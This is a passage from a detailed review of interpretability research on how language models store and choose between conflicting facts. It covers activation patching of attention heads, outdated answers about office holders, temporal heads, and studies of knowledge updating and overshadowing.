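They then patched individual heads. For each person, they used direct logit attribution to rank all the heads by how much they added to each answer's logit, then replaced the outputs of the 30 heads that added most to the contradicting answer. These heads could come from any layer, but 30 is about the number in a single layer, since the models have 25 or 32 heads per layer.

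The table shows how often patching from the clean twin flipped the answer. The real-world questions come from DynamicQA, a dataset that includes changing and disputed facts.

| Model | Best single layer, invented people | 30 heads, invented people | Best single layer, real-world questions | 30 heads, real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21.4% | 68.1% | 14.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 61.9% | 80.5% | 42.5% | 52.6% |
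| OPT-2.7B | 66.5% | 97.8% | 30.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.6% | 92.1% | 27.4% | 35.4% |

The best single layer was always close to the end of the network, such as layer 44 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. In every model, patching 30 heads worked better than patching a layer. GPT-2 XL's figures are low partly because it has 1,200 heads, so 30 heads are only 2.5% of its total, compared with almost 6% of Llama's 512. When the researchers patched the same percentage of heads in each model, GPT-2 XL's results followed much the same curve as Llama's.

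The high rates for heads are less surprising given how the researchers selected those heads. Knowing both answers, they picked for each person the heads that added most to the answer they wanted to remove. As with the single head that Yu and colleagues reversed, a flip alone isn't evidence that the heads arbitrate between the answers. Randomly chosen heads did worse on the real-world questions, which shows that the ranking found heads that matter to the answer, but not that those heads compare the two answers.

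Using JuICE to boost the heads that favoured the original answer also worked well, flipping between 84% and 99% of answers about invented people and between 48% and 78% of answers to real-world questions.

The gap between invented people and real-world questions has several possible causes. Pham and colleagues point out that they could not control how often the competing answers appeared in the models' original training data. Removing the contradictory passages from the additional training also can't remove a contradiction the model had already learned from the web, so the clean twin used as the donor may contain both answers. The researchers also scored real-world questions more strictly, comparing the whole answer instead of only the first token, as they did for invented people.

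The real-world conflicts were also partly artificial. The researchers trained the models on 2,000 DynamicQA passages, half of which they had altered to contradict the facts.

### Whether the answers have separate paths

Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits, or groups of components, retrieve the competing facts, and that the model reports whichever answer the prompt activates more strongly. The second claim is true of any transformer under greedy decoding, which always selects the answer with the higher logit, so only the claim about separate circuits could be false.

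The separation appears to be only partial. For each person, the researchers listed the 30 heads that added most to each answer, then removed any that appeared on both lists. On average, 7 to 14 heads remained on each list, so more than half of each list supported both answers.

The researchers also silenced heads by setting their outputs to zero. For the invented people, the table compares silencing all 30 heads that supported the contradicting answer with silencing only those that did not also support the original one.

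| Model | Answers flipped by silencing all 30 heads | Average number of specialised heads | Answers flipped by silencing only specialised heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6% | 13.4 | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 7.5 | 84.0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% | 13.9 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 7.3 | 81.7% |

In three of the four models, silencing fewer heads flipped far more answers. An example with invented numbers shows why this might happen. Suppose the shared heads add 6 to each university's logit, while specialised heads add another 2 to Ohfgrgr and 1.5 to Ukopnwm. Ohfgrgr then has the higher logit, 8 against 7.5. Silencing only its specialised heads lowers its logit to 6, so the answer flips to Ukopnwm. Silencing the shared heads as well leaves Ohfgrgr at 0 and Ukopnwm at 1.5, so the model instead outputs an unrelated word with a logit of 3.

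These results fit a mixture better than two separate paths. Many attention heads raise the scores of both answers, and a smaller group favours one. Chughtai and colleagues' account of how models recall undisputed facts would predict this pattern for two universities linked to the same person.

Even fewer heads were specialised on the real-world questions, between 5 and 11 on average. Silencing only those heads flipped slightly fewer answers than silencing all 30, and in Qwen3-4B the rate fell from 33.1% to 20.3%. So the evidence for separate paths is weakest for the facts that most resemble natural conflicts.

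A more direct test would track each answer's logit separately. If the two answers came from separate paths, silencing the heads behind Ohfgrgr should leave Ukopnwm's logit almost unchanged. A flip rate can't show whether the paths are separate, because it records only which answer the model gives. Finding several paths would not be enough either, since Hochman and colleagues found more than one for most undisputed facts.

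### The search for a shared conflict circuit

A network might instead have one group of heads that handles every conflict, whatever the subject. To look for one, Pham and colleagues counted how often each head appeared among the top 30 for either answer across the 1,000 people with contradictory biographies. They tried several cut-offs and got the most flips from heads that appeared for at least half of the people. They then patched that same set for everyone.

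| Model | Heads in the shared set | Answers flipped, invented people | Answers flipped, real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 of 1,200 | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27 of 512 | 46.9% | 29.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 14 of 1,024 | 33.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 of 1,152 | 51.5% | 14.2% |

The researchers call these rates modest and think a universal conflict circuit is unlikely, though they accept that a better search might find one. The test is very weak evidence for GPT-2 XL because only five heads qualified. In Qwen3-4B, however, a fixed set of 24 heads flipped about half the answers about invented people, compared with 92.1% for 30 heads chosen separately for each person.

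A higher rate wouldn't have established a conflict circuit either, because heads that carry a university's name to the final position for every person, including people with only one biography, would also qualify. Establishing one would require finding heads that behave differently when the stored answers disagree. The test also considers only heads that add directly to an answer's logit. A head that affected which answer won by changing what later heads do might add nothing directly to either logit, in which case the test would miss it.

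### Reasons for caution about the late layers

Ranking components by direct contribution tends to favour late layers, whose outputs have fewer layers left to pass through. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured this bias in one model, where the ranking gave the later half of the network about twice as much credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, only slightly more than the 29% for the earlier half. These components were individual neurons, so the bias may differ in size for attention heads.

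*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports similar evidence from Chinchilla, a much larger model with 70 billion parameters. The direct effects of 45 attention heads and MLPs accounted for almost all of the model's performance on multiple-choice questions. The components' total effects, which include their influence on later components, correlated only somewhat with their direct effects.

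Pham and colleagues' experiments on whole layers don't depend on this ranking, and their effects also peak near the end of the network. But the researchers patched only the final position, where Agarwal's swaps also worked mainly in the late layers, even for undisputed capitals. Patching there should therefore produce a late peak for almost any fact, so the peak is weak evidence that the conflict itself arises late.

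Another limit is that Pham and colleagues left MLPs out of all their interventions. They did this because they had used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's attention and MLP changed the probabilities of the two answers, and attention changed them more. They acknowledge that a fuller account would have to include MLPs.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) provide evidence in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that MLPs matter for this kind of fact. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-2 XL, on invented facts about which actors had appeared together in which films. They then ran the original model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in for selected tokens or components. Unlike activation patching, this doesn't overwrite what the network has already computed, so it can distinguish a component that retrieves a fact from one that only passes it on.

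Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the final token produced nearly the full effect of fine-tuning, while using them everywhere else had almost no effect. At the final token, the new facts depended on MLPs in the last layers. The attention weights could come from a model that had learned the same kind of task but not those facts. The results were similar when the researchers shuffled the casts of real films, which contradicted what the models might already have known.

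In Pham and colleagues' models, MLPs in the last layers may well help retrieve the competing universities. Patching attention could still flip the answer, because it changes the input to those MLPs.

Nief and colleagues' result also means that fine-tuning itself may account for some of the late activity. Pham and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL for 40 epochs on 3,000 short texts, which is very different from a web-scale training run in which two versions of a fact appear at scattered points. They acknowledge that conflicts created this way may not have the same structure as natural ones.

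### When several answers are true

Some questions have several correct answers, so a model can store them all without contradiction. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how a model lists three of them. They asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. For China, both models answered Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou.

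A model could produce such a list by retrieving one new answer at a time, or by retrieving all the answers at every step and holding back those it has already given. To tell these apart, Yan and Jia applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP layer just before each answer. They kept only lists in which all three answers were correct. Depending on the model, these were about 70% of the city lists but only 10% to 15% of the song and film lists.

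The results supported the idea that the models retrieve everything and then suppress repeats. The process had three parts:

1. In the middle layers, attention copied information about the subject, such as China, to the final position.
2. From the middle layers onward, MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including any that the model had already given.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowered their logits, and MLPs strengthened the effect.

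Just before the model gave its second city, it still raised the logit of Beijing, then lowered it again. MLPs raised the answers' logits much more than attention did, which is another reason to doubt an account of rival answers based on attention alone. Yan and Jia caution that they used only one prompt template per model and dataset, and that their method can't always distinguish a component that recalls an answer from one that amplifies an answer already present.

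They also blocked attention from the final position to particular words to see how the MLPs' outputs changed. When attention to the earlier answers was blocked, the MLPs suppressed those answers less, as expected, but also promoted new answers less. Having Beijing in the text therefore seems to help the model name Shanghai, as well as preventing it from naming Beijing again.

This shows that a network can raise several stored answers at once, which must happen for them to compete. But the suppression depends on an answer that is already in the text, so it can't explain why the model names Beijing first, or why it places Cavalli at one university before either university has been mentioned. In those cases, the model may report the answer with the highest logit. Pham and colleagues asked for only one university, so their results don't show whether a model with two stored answers would give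 both if asked for two.

### A separate signal for choosing between facts

A model might also keep two facts available and use a separate signal to choose between them. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this with prompts such as "Consider Argentina and Canada. What is the capital city of the first one?" The model might retrieve only Buenos Aires, or it might retrieve both capitals and then select one. The two facts don't contradict each other, and the prompt makes clear which one to report, but the mechanism being tested could also settle a conflict.

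The main test used the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. Wei and colleagues fitted four linear probes to the vector at the end of the prompt. One recovered the two countries, two others recovered the first and second capitals, and the last recovered which position the prompt had asked for. The test then had three steps:

1. At layer 26, change only the part of the vector that encodes the requested position, giving it the value it would have if the prompt had asked for the other country.
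2. Check that the answer shifts towards the other capital, while the probes for the countries and both capitals change no more than they do after random edits of the same size.
3. Copy the edited state into two continuations. At a later layer, set the position signal to "first" in one and "second" in the other, and check that each continuation favours the matching capital.

The last step makes the test strict, because changing the signal back should not recover Buenos Aires if the edit at layer 26 had replaced it with Ottawa.

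On new questions, the edit shifted the answer more than any control edit did for 37 of 40 questions in the first group and all 44 in the second, and it always left the other probes' readings within the allowed range. The strict step required at least 60% of the questions in each group to pass at the same three layers. Layers 27, 28 and 29 met that requirement, with 24 to 28 questions passing in the first group and 32 to 34 in the second.

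When the researchers changed the vector at the word "first" or "second" in the earliest layer, the answer changed, but restoring the original choice at layers 15 to 19 recovered the original answer for at most 2 of 40 and 1 of 44 questions. So an edit that changes the answer doesn't necessarily show that the network has two candidate answers available.

The positive result shows that the network can still reach both capitals after the choice has changed, but it doesn't quite show that a single vector holds both in usable form. The remaining layers can still attend to the two country names, and the vectors at those names may carry the capitals, as Geva and colleagues' account of recall suggests. The position signal might then direct attention to one country or the other.

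The strict test succeeded only in that base model. Wei and colleagues also tried instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and none of them got as far as the two continuations.

| Instruction-tuned model | Task | Where the test stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Continents | No layer met the criteria for the initial edit |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Capitals | The edit changed the position signal but not the answer beyond the controls |
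| Llama 3.2 3B | Capitals | Two later layers passed, but the test required three |
| Gemma 3 4B | Capitals | The edit worked on new questions, but too few answers shifted |

Llama and Gemma answered all 196 questions about capitals correctly and Qwen missed one, so the models did not fail the test for lack of knowledge. Gemma came closest to passing. On every new question, the edit changed Gemma's position signal more than any control did, but it shifted the answer more than the controls did on only about 60% of them. The test required 32 of 52 questions to pass at each of three layers in both groups. Gemma's counts were 32, 32 and 31 in one group, and 31, 31 and 29 in the other.

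Instruction-tuned models may still have a way of selecting between facts despite these failures, because the probes detect only linear patterns and a model could encode the choice in some other form. But the evidence for a separate selection signal comes from only one small base model and one kind of fact. Those prompts also specify which fact to report, while the prompt about Cavalli contains nothing that would determine which university to report.

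## The former office holder and the current one

Pham and colleagues created a conflict by training models on contradictory biographies. Ordinary web text can also create one when someone new takes office. Pages from 2010 name Nicolas Sarkozy as France's head of state, and pages from 2013 name François Hollande. A date in the question can then cue either name.

In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) used this cue to study outdated answers. A model that names a former office holder may never have learned who came next, or it may have stored the successor's name but given it a lower score. A search result or a change to the weights can supply a missing fact, but if the model has already stored the fact, a better question may be enough to retrieve it.

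### Separating a missing fact from a less favoured one

The researchers took their cases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and covered five roles: head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. Each record pairs two consecutive holders of one post. The earlier holder served for at least 180 days, and the handover fell between 2010 and 2024, with a gap or overlap of at most 60 days between the two terms. Automatic rules selected all 8,746 records, and a planned manual check of 200 is not yet complete.

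Each record has a plain question, such as "Who is the head of state of France?", and a dated one, such as "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" The year always falls within the newer holder's term. Instead of letting the model write a reply, the researchers scored the two names:

score(name) = average of ln P(token) over the tokens in the name

Averaging keeps long names from losing just because they have more tokens. The researchers count a record as a parametric temporal conflict if it meets two conditions:

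- With the plain question, the older name scores higher.
- With the dated question, the newer name scores higher.

Their formal definition requires the newer name to be much more probable under the dated question, but when they count cases, they only require it to score higher.

Two names that a model has never learned could also swap places when the wording changes. To exclude these cases, the researchers kept a record only if the newer name scored at least −3 under the dated question, or about 5% per token. This filter is fairly lenient, because the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the earlier ones. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1 in 10,000 and each of the other three a probability of 1. The score is ln(0.0001) / 4, or about −2.3, so the record passes even though the model would almost never output that name.

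### What a date in the question changes

Hossain and colleagues tested four base models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. With the plain question, the older name scored higher in only 53.0% to 54.4% of all 8,746 records, which include people the models may have no information about.

In some records, the newer name is also outdated, so the test compares two former office holders. For example, Emmanuel Macron succeeded Hollande in 2017, so neither Sarkozy nor Hollande is the right answer to the plain question for a model trained on recent text.

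The table gives percentages of all 8,746 records. The last column follows from the other three by subtraction.

| Model | Newer name higher, no date | Newer name higher, with date | Date moved the newer name ahead | Date moved the older name ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.0% | 47.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.6% | 47.6% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.0% | 49.7% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
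| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 50.5% | 7.3% | 2.8% |

The newer name scored higher only about half the time, even with a date that made it correct. The date also changed some records in the wrong direction. In the smallest model, these wrong changes were nearly as common as the right ones, so many of its apparent conflicts may be pairs of names with such similar scores that any rewording could reverse their order. The evidence of real conflicts is stronger for Llama, where right changes were more than twice as common as wrong ones.

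The next table covers only the records that passed the filter. Its last two columns show how often the newer name came out ahead in the confirmed conflicts when the researchers either put "In [year]:" before the plain question or added an instruction to answer with the current, most up-to-date fact.

| Model | Records passing the filter | Confirmed conflicts | Share of passing records | Newer name higher with "In [year]:" | Newer name higher when asked for the current fact |
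|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.2% | 101 | 4.1% | 61.4% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.8% | 248 | 7.1% | 78.2% | 27.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.6% | 481 | 8.5% | 79.4% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.1% | 596 | 10.3% | 80.5% | 19.3% |

The researchers selected these conflicts because adding "As of [year]" had already put the newer name ahead. The 61% to 81% is therefore the rate at which the effect carried over to a second wording, "In [year]:". The abstract presents it more broadly, as the rate at which a date recovers the newer fact.

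Telling the model to give the current fact worked much less well than giving it a date. This may be partly because the newer name in the record is often no longer current. A base model also has no clear indication of which year "current" means. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a related problem in OLMo2 base models, whose training data ends around 2023. When researchers asked for the most recent instance of a recurring event, the models gave the current answer for 4% of prompts and a real but older one for 81%.

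Scores for two names are also a poor guide to what a model would write. When Hossain and colleagues let the models complete the text freely, they often gave definitions, such as "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." On conflicts from a held-out test set, the models gave the newer name in only 1% to 15% of replies when the year came first. Qwen2.5 7B gave it more often without the year, in 21% of replies. The researchers attribute this to using base models, which tend to continue a question instead of answering it. They left out instruction-tuned models because chat training might obscure what the weights hold, so it is unclear how often a deployed assistant has this kind of conflict.

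### Why the former holder might score higher

A person who held an office for years has had more time to appear in web pages than a recent successor. Suppose the training text contains ten pages for each year of a person's term. If the former holder served nine years and the successor has served one, the former holder has 90 pages and the successor has 10. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the former holder a margin of ln(90 / 10), or about 2.2. Naming a year in the question could overcome that lead by favouring what the model learned from pages about that year.

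Other evidence makes the idea plausible. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that across checkpoints of OLMo, the model was more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in the training text. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of 31 models, found that more frequent names also tended to make a model keep its stored answer over one in the prompt.

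In the three larger models, conflicts were most common for handovers in 2020 and 2021, which also fits this explanation. A successor who took office much earlier has had time to appear in many pages, while one who took office close to the end of the training data may be missing from the weights. Conflict should be most likely for handovers between these two periods.

But Hossain and colleagues did not count how often any name appeared in the training data. They compared different models, which can't isolate the effect of exposure because the models also differ in size, training text and cutoff date. The former holder may not even appear on more pages. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) points out that recent documents outnumber old ones in web crawls, partly because people update old pages. Researchers could test the effect of exposure directly by counting the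 pages that link each person to the office in a public training corpus, much as Yu and colleagues counted countries and capitals in the Pile.

The researchers also looked at whether different models had conflicts over the same facts. Mistral and Llama shared 193 conflicts, while the two Qwen models shared only 38, despite their common architecture and training data. The researchers took this as a hint that the recency of the training data matters more than the model family. However, Mistral and Llama each have many more conflicts, so they would share more by chance. Relative to the number of conflicts each model has, the two Qwen models overlap at least as much.

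### Patching and steering with a date

To find where in the network a date takes effect, Hossain and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last token from a run on the dated question into a run on the plain one. They did this one layer at a time and checked which name scored higher. Copying at the best layer flipped the answer in 72% to 85% of the confirmed conflicts. Copying in roughly the first 60% of the network's depth had almost no effect.

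They conclude that the preference for the older name is located in a band of upper layers. The patch may instead transplant an answer that the dated run has nearly finished computing. In Llama, the best layer was the last of 32, after which the model only converts the vector to logits. Replacing the vector there must give the plain run the dated run's prediction for the first token of the name, whatever process produced that prediction. The flip rate may be 82% instead of close to 100% because the patch doesn't directly change the predictions for later tokens in the name.

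The best layer was the second to last in Mistral and the fifth from the end in both Qwen models, so the same concern applies to them, though less fully. It also applies to the late peak that Pham and colleagues found for invented biographies. The patching shows that the date's effect reaches the last token in the second half of the network, but not where the model gives the older name its advantage.

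The steering experiment is less open to this objection. For each of the five roles, the researchers averaged the change that a date makes to the vector at the last token:

Δ = average of (vector with date − vector without date)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the vector in the plain run. Because Δ is an average over many countries or companies, it can't contain the name of one particular successor, so it must work by changing how the model retrieves or ranks names. For comparison, they added a random vector of the same length. They also added Δ at an early layer, where patching had flipped at most 9% of answers. The table shows how often each change put the newer name ahead in the confirmed conflicts.

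| Model | Δ at the best patching layer | Random vector at that layer | Δ at an early layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.5% | 25.7% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61.7% | 17.7% | 44.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.3% | 24.1% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 31.2% | 45.6% |

Δ flipped clearly more answers than the random vector in the two Qwen models, but only 5 to 7 percentage points more in the other two. The random vector flipped up to 31% of the answers, which suggests that many of the conflicts had small margins.

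These figures may overstate Δ's effect, because the researchers computed it from the same records they tested it on. When they computed it from one set of countries and organisations and tested it on another, it flipped 32% to 54% of conflicts, though the test sets contained only 32 to 87 conflicts. It also changed the preferred name in 15% to 22% of records that had no conflict. A vector built without any dates did about equally well. It was computed from the difference between questions where the model favoured the newer name and conflicts where it favoured the older one.

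The steering results don't support the claim about location either, because Δ worked at least as well in the early layer for two of the four models here, and for all four on the held-out records. In the early layers, a date shifts the vector in nearly the same direction for every question, so Δ may be little more than a general signal that the question contains a date, and later layers then use that signal. Hossain and colleagues accept that the effect depends on the direction and not on a particular layer.

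All these interventions require knowing which questions involve a conflict. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect conflicts from the vector at the best patching layer. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen conflict gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record without one, was 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An earlier version had scored 0.60 to 0.69, but records about the same country or organisation appeared in both its training and test data. At the main threshold, the corrected probe caught between 3% and 23% of conflicts. A deployed system could add a date to every question more easily than it could find the ones that need it.

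### Attention heads that respond to dates

A date in a prompt can affect the answer only if some part of the network carries information about the date to where the answer is produced. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that do this in three chat models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. They used prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was" and estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to favoring the answer for that year over the answer for another year. They dropped the connections that contributed little and compared the rest with those that the same analysis found for timeless facts, such as the number of sides of a triangle.

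A few heads appeared in nearly all the networks for dated facts and in none for timeless ones. Llama 2 7B had two of these temporal heads, layer 15 head 0 and layer 18 head 3, and each of the other models had one. They attend mainly to the date and the subject. When the researchers replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", the heads still contributed, though less strongly, so they respond to more than numerals.

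Park and colleagues then silenced the heads. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer before and after, counting only the candidate answers for each question.

| Model | Presidents | Chief executives | Timeless facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 80.7% → 75.6% | 27.5% → 21.3% | 61.8% → 61.7% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 57.2% → 49.4% | 19.6% → 16.6% | 62.7% → 62.6% |
| Phi-3 mini | 72.1% → 69.6% | 30.8% → 30.7% | 59.8% → 60.6% |

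The heads matter more for dated facts than for timeless ones, but the models keep most of their performance without them. Phi-3 appears to show the largest effect of the three. Its average over all seven kinds of dated fact fell from 35.4% to 26.0%, but nearly all of that drop comes from questions about defence budgets, where it fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. The datasets are also small, with 65 cases each for presidents and chief executives.

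For South Korea, wrong answers became more probable around the years when the presidency changed. The researchers also corrected some wrong answers by saving an attention head's value vectors from prompts that the model answered correctly, then adding them at the position of the date in another prompt. In one example, the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev. In Llama 2, this method worked most often with layer 18 head 3.

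The temporal heads in Llama 2 are around the middle of its 32 layers, just before the depth at which patching began to work in the models that Hossain and colleagues studied. Although the two studies used different models, this would fit a process in which a date influences the choice of name in the middle layers and the late layers carry the result. It would also fit the finding by Niwa and colleagues that some information about the year reaches the final position through the subject's name. But temporal heads help to explain only what happens when the prompt refers to a date, so they do not explain why a model favours the older name when the prompt doesn't mention one.

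### Whether changing facts are harder to correct

A model that has stored two answers could be easier or harder to correct through the prompt than a model that has stored one. Kim and colleagues found that models keep a stored answer more often when they give it a high probability. Two answers have to share the probability, so each should be easier to displace. Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) expected the opposite in *DYNAMICQA*, because a new answer would have to displace several stored answers instead of one.

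They collected 5,689 questions about static, changing and disputed facts. They separated static facts from changing ones by counting how often editors had changed each Wikidata entry. The disputed facts, such as which ethnic group lactose intolerance affects most, came from controversial Wikipedia articles where editors kept reversing each other's wording. The annotators found it hard to decide what was really in dispute, and their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

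The researchers asked each question of three chat models with about 7 billion parameters, both with and without a passage. They called a model "persuaded" if it switched from its earlier answer to the passage's, and "stubborn" if it repeated its earlier answer even though the passage contradicted it.

| Model | Persuaded: static / changing / disputed | Stubborn: static / changing / disputed |
|---|---|---|
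| Llama 2 7B | 78.4% / 61.0% / 63.8% | 6.2% / 9.4% / 9.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.5% / 51.6% / 62.5% | 5.4% / 7.0% / 6.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.5% / 44.8% / 59.5% | 6.9% / 7.5% / 7.4% |

The models gave the passages' answers less often on changing and disputed facts, and Marjanović and colleagues conclude that stored conflict makes facts harder to update. But repeating earlier answers accounts for little of the gap. On changing facts, Llama 2 failed to give the passage's answer in 34% of cases and repeated its earlier answer in only 9%. In most of the failures, its reply changed but still did not match the passage, which looks more like difficulty in using the passage than persistence of a stored answer.

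The number of edits was the strongest predictor of whether a passage would persuade Llama 2, but the full statistical model explained only 14% of the variation. The researchers also sampled ten answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and measured how widely they varied. This spread measures stored conflict more directly than the number of edits does, but it had essentially no correlation with how far a passage shifted the model's output. Llama 2's answers varied most on disputed facts, and slightly less on changing facts than on static ones.

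MULAN, another 2024 study, had reached the opposite conclusion, that changing facts are easier to update. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran both studies in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* to find out why the results differed. They point out that an edit to Wikidata doesn't mean that a fact has changed. A film's director stays the same however often editors correct the entry, but DynamicQA could label that fact as changing. MULAN instead sorted facts by type and treated as changing only those whose answers can differ over time.

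Dey and colleagues then applied DynamicQA's own measure, the coherent persuasion score, to both datasets. The score is the average distance between a model's output probabilities with and without the passage, so a higher score means the passage had more effect.

| Model | DynamicQA: static / changing | MULAN: static / changing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.86 / 6.61 | 5.95 / 7.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.84 / 5.66 | 4.31 / 5.94 |
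| Qwen2 7B | 3.94 / 3.38 | 4.39 / 4.90 |

When DynamicQA's measure was applied to MULAN's facts, the direction of the result reversed in all three models, so the choice of facts explains much of the disagreement. Applying MULAN's measure to DynamicQA's questions gave mixed results. MULAN's way of sorting facts fits the question better, so the claim that changing facts resist correction looks doubtful.

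MULAN doesn't show that stored conflict makes correction easier, either. Without a passage, Llama 2 answered 56% of MULAN's static questions correctly but 39% of its changing ones, and the other two models showed similar gaps. Dey and colleagues also found that DynamicQA's original code had mis-scored answers given without a passage. With the code fixed, Llama 2 got 23% of DynamicQA's static questions right and 18% of its changing ones. In both datasets, the models often answered incorrectly without a passage, and neither study checked whether a model had stored two answers before trying to correct it.

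## A common fact that displaces a rare one

The former and current holders of an office are rival answers to the same question, but a model can also give a wrong answer when the facts it has learned are compatible. For example, facts about Jaguar the carmaker don't contradict facts about jaguars the big cats, but because the two share a name, a model can answer a question about one with a fact about the other.

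### Names with two meanings

*To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on 49 names that belong both to a company and to something else, such as an animal, a fruit, a mythological figure or a person. The models ranged from Gemma and Mistral, with about 7 billion parameters each, to GPT-4o. The researchers kept a name only if every model could describe each meaning when the prompt specified it.

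The researchers then asked for a property that should apply to only one of the two. For example, "Provide the founding year for Jaguar" refers to the company, because an animal has no founding year. Another version of each prompt named the type, as in "company Jaguar". The researchers scored whether the reply was about the right thing, not whether the year was correct.

To find out which meaning of an ambiguous name a model preferred, researchers gave it a list of such names, all of one kind, and asked it to group them by what they had in common. All six models read the animal and fruit names as animals and fruits, but read the names of people and places as companies. The lists may have influenced these readings, since Jaguar next to Penguin and Lynx suggests animals, while Ford next to Tesla and Boeing suggests companies.

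The table shows how often the models' replies were about the right thing, averaged over all six.

| Prompt | Preferred meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Names only the property | 85.4% | 74.5% |
| Names the property and the type | 99.0% | 85.1% |

Every model had already described both meanings, so ignorance doesn't explain the lower scores in the last column. Even when the prompt named the type, the models got the less preferred meaning wrong about 15% of the time. When asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation.

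Sedova and colleagues suspected that models prefer whichever meaning of a name was more common in their training data. They had no access to that data, so they used Wikipedia page views as a substitute. The pages for the companies Amazon and Nike had 38 million and 18 million views, far more than any other company in the mythology group. No model gave the mythological meaning of either name unless the prompt specified it. When a company shared its name with a more popular person, as with Tesla and Disney, the models tended to answer about the person.

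This evidence is correlational, and page views are a loose measure of what a name usually refers to. Boeing the company had only about 1.5 times as many page views as its founder, yet no model took "Boeing" alone to mean the founder. Writers usually call him William Boeing, so page views may greatly understate how often the surname alone refers to the company.

The same study tested self-consistency by turning each model's replies into yes-or-no questions and asking the model to answer them. Llama 3 70B confirmed more than 80% of the information it had given, while Mistral 7B failed to confirm over 30% for preferred meanings and 60% for the others. These denials are poor evidence of a second stored answer. For example, GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that same date as the correct one.

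### What "frequency" counts

Researchers use the word "frequency" for at least three different counts. Suppose a question asks where an obscure composer was born, and the right answer is Vienna. The relevant counts, with invented numbers, are:

- entity frequency, or how often the composer appears in the training data (200 pages)
- answer frequency, or how often Vienna appears (5 million pages)
- pairing frequency, or how often the composer and Vienna appear together (30 pages)

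Yu and colleagues made all three counts for countries and capitals. The counts tend to rise together, because a famous composer appears on more pages of every kind, but they can affect the answer differently. A model has more chances to learn about a composer who appears often, while the high frequency of Vienna might lead it to answer "Vienna" for composers born elsewhere. Even the pairing frequency only roughly measures how often the pages state the birthplace, because some of the 30 pages may mention a concert in Vienna and not the birth.

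In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) addressed this last problem by counting documents that answer a question. They studied nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pre-training corpus is public. For each question in two standard datasets, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents from a corpus of 97 million. They kept the documents that contained the right answer, then had another language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. One question asked who had won college women's basketball the previous year, and the answer was South Carolina. A page that only mentioned another team's loss to South Carolina contained the name but didn't answer the question.

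Gu and colleagues call the resulting number "answer frequency", although it is closer to a verified pairing frequency. Their models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions with over 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five. The trend was weaker when the prompt included a passage with the answer. The models with 561 million parameters didn't show the trend, but they answered at most 1.4% of questions correctly without a passage, so their accuracy could vary only slightly.

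This evidence is also correlational, although Gu and colleagues knew the whole corpus. Facts that appear in many documents may be easier to learn for other reasons, such as involving famous people or having simple answers. The study didn't count documents that support a rival answer. A model may fail on a rare fact because it never learned the fact, not because a common one displaced it.

### Measuring knowledge overshadowing

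Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied displacement more directly in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. They use the term "knowledge overshadowing" when one part of a question outweighs another, so that the model answers as if the other part were missing. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, opens with the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un as a famous singer in North Korea, an answer that fits "North Korea" but not "singer".

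Their measure requires two groups of training examples that share most of their words. Examples in the common group have answer A, and those in the rare group have answer B. After training, the researchers calculate

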